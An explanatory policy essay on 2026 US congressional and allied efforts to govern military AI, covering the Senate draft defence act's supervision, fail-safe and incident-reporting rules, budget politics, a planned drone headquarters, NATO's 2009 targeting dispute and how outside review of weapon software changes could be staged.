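Senators drafted their own AI rules the same week Trump signed NSPM-11. Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced a bill on 8 June 2026, and by 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee had put most of it into its draft defence act for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association. Legislators can write a rule quickly when the committee's leaders agree.

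The draft is much more detailed than the Pentagon's present directive. Designers would have to let operators supervise and stop a system, and include a fail-safe for manual control. The system would have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it and keep a record of the data and logic behind each target. The director of operational testing would check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. This would be a large new job for an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

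The committee also wants an incident repository, a shared record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. If a fault appears once in 2,000 uses and ten units each use the software 200 times, any one unit has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault, but the chance that at least one of them sees it is 63 per cent. The repository would not force anyone to act on its contents. The Army, for example, had left a known fault in Patriot unfixed before 2003.

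The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to prohibit in a separate bill. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

The House committee approved a less detailed text in early June. It would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let officials decide how to handle most of them. If this version becomes law, Congress will mostly have repeated an order the president has already given.

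As of early December 2026, neither text was known to have become law. In November, negotiators were still working on a combined act, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The AI rules were probably not the main difficulty. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the act to be settled together with military spending. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the total budget the hardest dispute, followed by Iran. Disputes over other issues can therefore delay a rule on target records for months.

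Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and the new Congress has to start again. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades, so failing to pass one would be unusual. The new majority might write stricter AI rules than the present one, though the president could veto them.

Trump's memorandum took effect on the day he signed it, while the Senate text still had no legal force almost six months after the committee finished it. A statute has the advantage that the next secretary cannot cancel it with a signature. But the cuts to the civilian-harm programme showed that a law does more to keep an office in existence than to protect its work.

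Congress also needs information, and suppliers hold some of the best. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their dealings with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. Contractors must withhold communications that officials decide are privileged. A committee that wanted to know whether a supplier had warned the Pentagon about a targeting fault might now have to argue with the White House first.

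### What a new command needs from Congress

Trump re-established US Space Command under existing law in 2019, which is a good precedent for setting up Hegseth's planned drone headquarters without a new statute. Congress has more control over what such a headquarters can do than over whether it is created. The Senate must confirm its commander, and the planners intend to choose a nominee in January, just as the Democratic majority takes over.

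Congress could also grant some of the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants. According to National Law Review, the Senate committee's draft would authorise a similar headquarters with its own budget line, career fields and power to run operational tests, but with narrower buying powers. The testing power would speed up fielding but would also let the people who want a weapon judge whether it works. The House text has no equivalent provision.

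Money may matter more than the legal form. The Legal 500 lists the Pentagon's Drone Dominance initiative, at $53.6 billion, among programmes that depended heavily on a separate, party-line budget bill. If Congress doesn't pass that bill, legislators will have to find the money elsewhere, and the new commander could start with far fewer drones than planned.

### Allies who answer to their own laws

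A coalition commander cannot simply order every contingent to follow a new rule. Each government has its own legal duties, and many restrict what their troops may do through national caveats. For instance, the first Additional Protocol's duty to review new weapons binds most NATO members but not the United States, which never ratified the protocol.

NATO's dispute over Afghan drug traffickers is a clear case, though it did not involve AI. In October 2008 the alliance's defence ministers agreed in Budapest that troops could attack traffickers and laboratories that supported the insurgency, if the troops' own governments consented. In January 2009 General John Craddock, an American and NATO's top commander in Europe, issued broader guidance, under which troops would no longer need evidence that each trafficker or laboratory was a legitimate military target.

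General Egon Ramms, the German officer who ran the headquarters between Craddock and Kabul, objected. The staff of General McKiernan, the American commander in Afghanistan, also objected, because they thought the guidance would break the law of war and the force's existing rules. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported the quarrel before the end of the month, and NATO kept to the narrower rule. That August, a US Senate committee reported that the military had put about 50 traffickers with links to the insurgency on its target list. The allies had delayed the change and removed its most permissive part, but had not prevented it.

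A shared AI system could cause the same kind of argument more often, because its software changes more often. Suppose a coalition of ten countries wants to let its drones search for targets after losing their radio links. If each country has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its legal review within a month, and the reviews are independent, the chance that all ten finish by then is about 35 per cent. The commander could go ahead with the countries that are ready, but crews on the same network would then work under different rules, and an officer who received a partner's recommendation would have to find out which rules it was made under.

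### When the delay is worth having

Requiring an outsider's consent is plainly an obstacle when the outsider adds only delay. If jamming is bringing down a unit's drones and the supplier takes three weeks to find someone who can unlock a settings file, the wait makes nobody safer. But if the supplier takes three weeks because its engineers have found that the new software mistakes ambulances for army trucks, the wait serves the purpose of testing. The same contract clause could require the supplier's agreement in both cases.

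When Ramms and McKiernan's staff raised allied objections in 2009, they were defending the requirement to have evidence about a person before killing them. Nobody under Craddock could approve removing that requirement on behalf of every allied government. An American force acting alone might have dropped it that January.

Outsiders can also hold up a safeguard. A supplier may refuse to disclose how a model was trained, citing trade secrets, and an ally may refuse to share its strike records with an incident repository. There is no good reason to expect every outside veto to favour caution, though people who want more outside control of military AI sometimes assume it will.

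A military can reduce the harm from waiting for outside review by sorting changes according to how much damage they could do before anyone reversed them. A patch that helps a drone hold its course under jamming could go out at once, with outside review afterwards. Outside review should come first when a change lets a drone choose its own targets, because a later objection cannot help people the drone has already killed. American law now treats the two kinds of change much alike, since Congress can learn of either after it takes effect. Congress must be notified of a waiver of the senior weapons review within 30 days, so a unit with a 60-day waiver could use half of it before any legislator knew.
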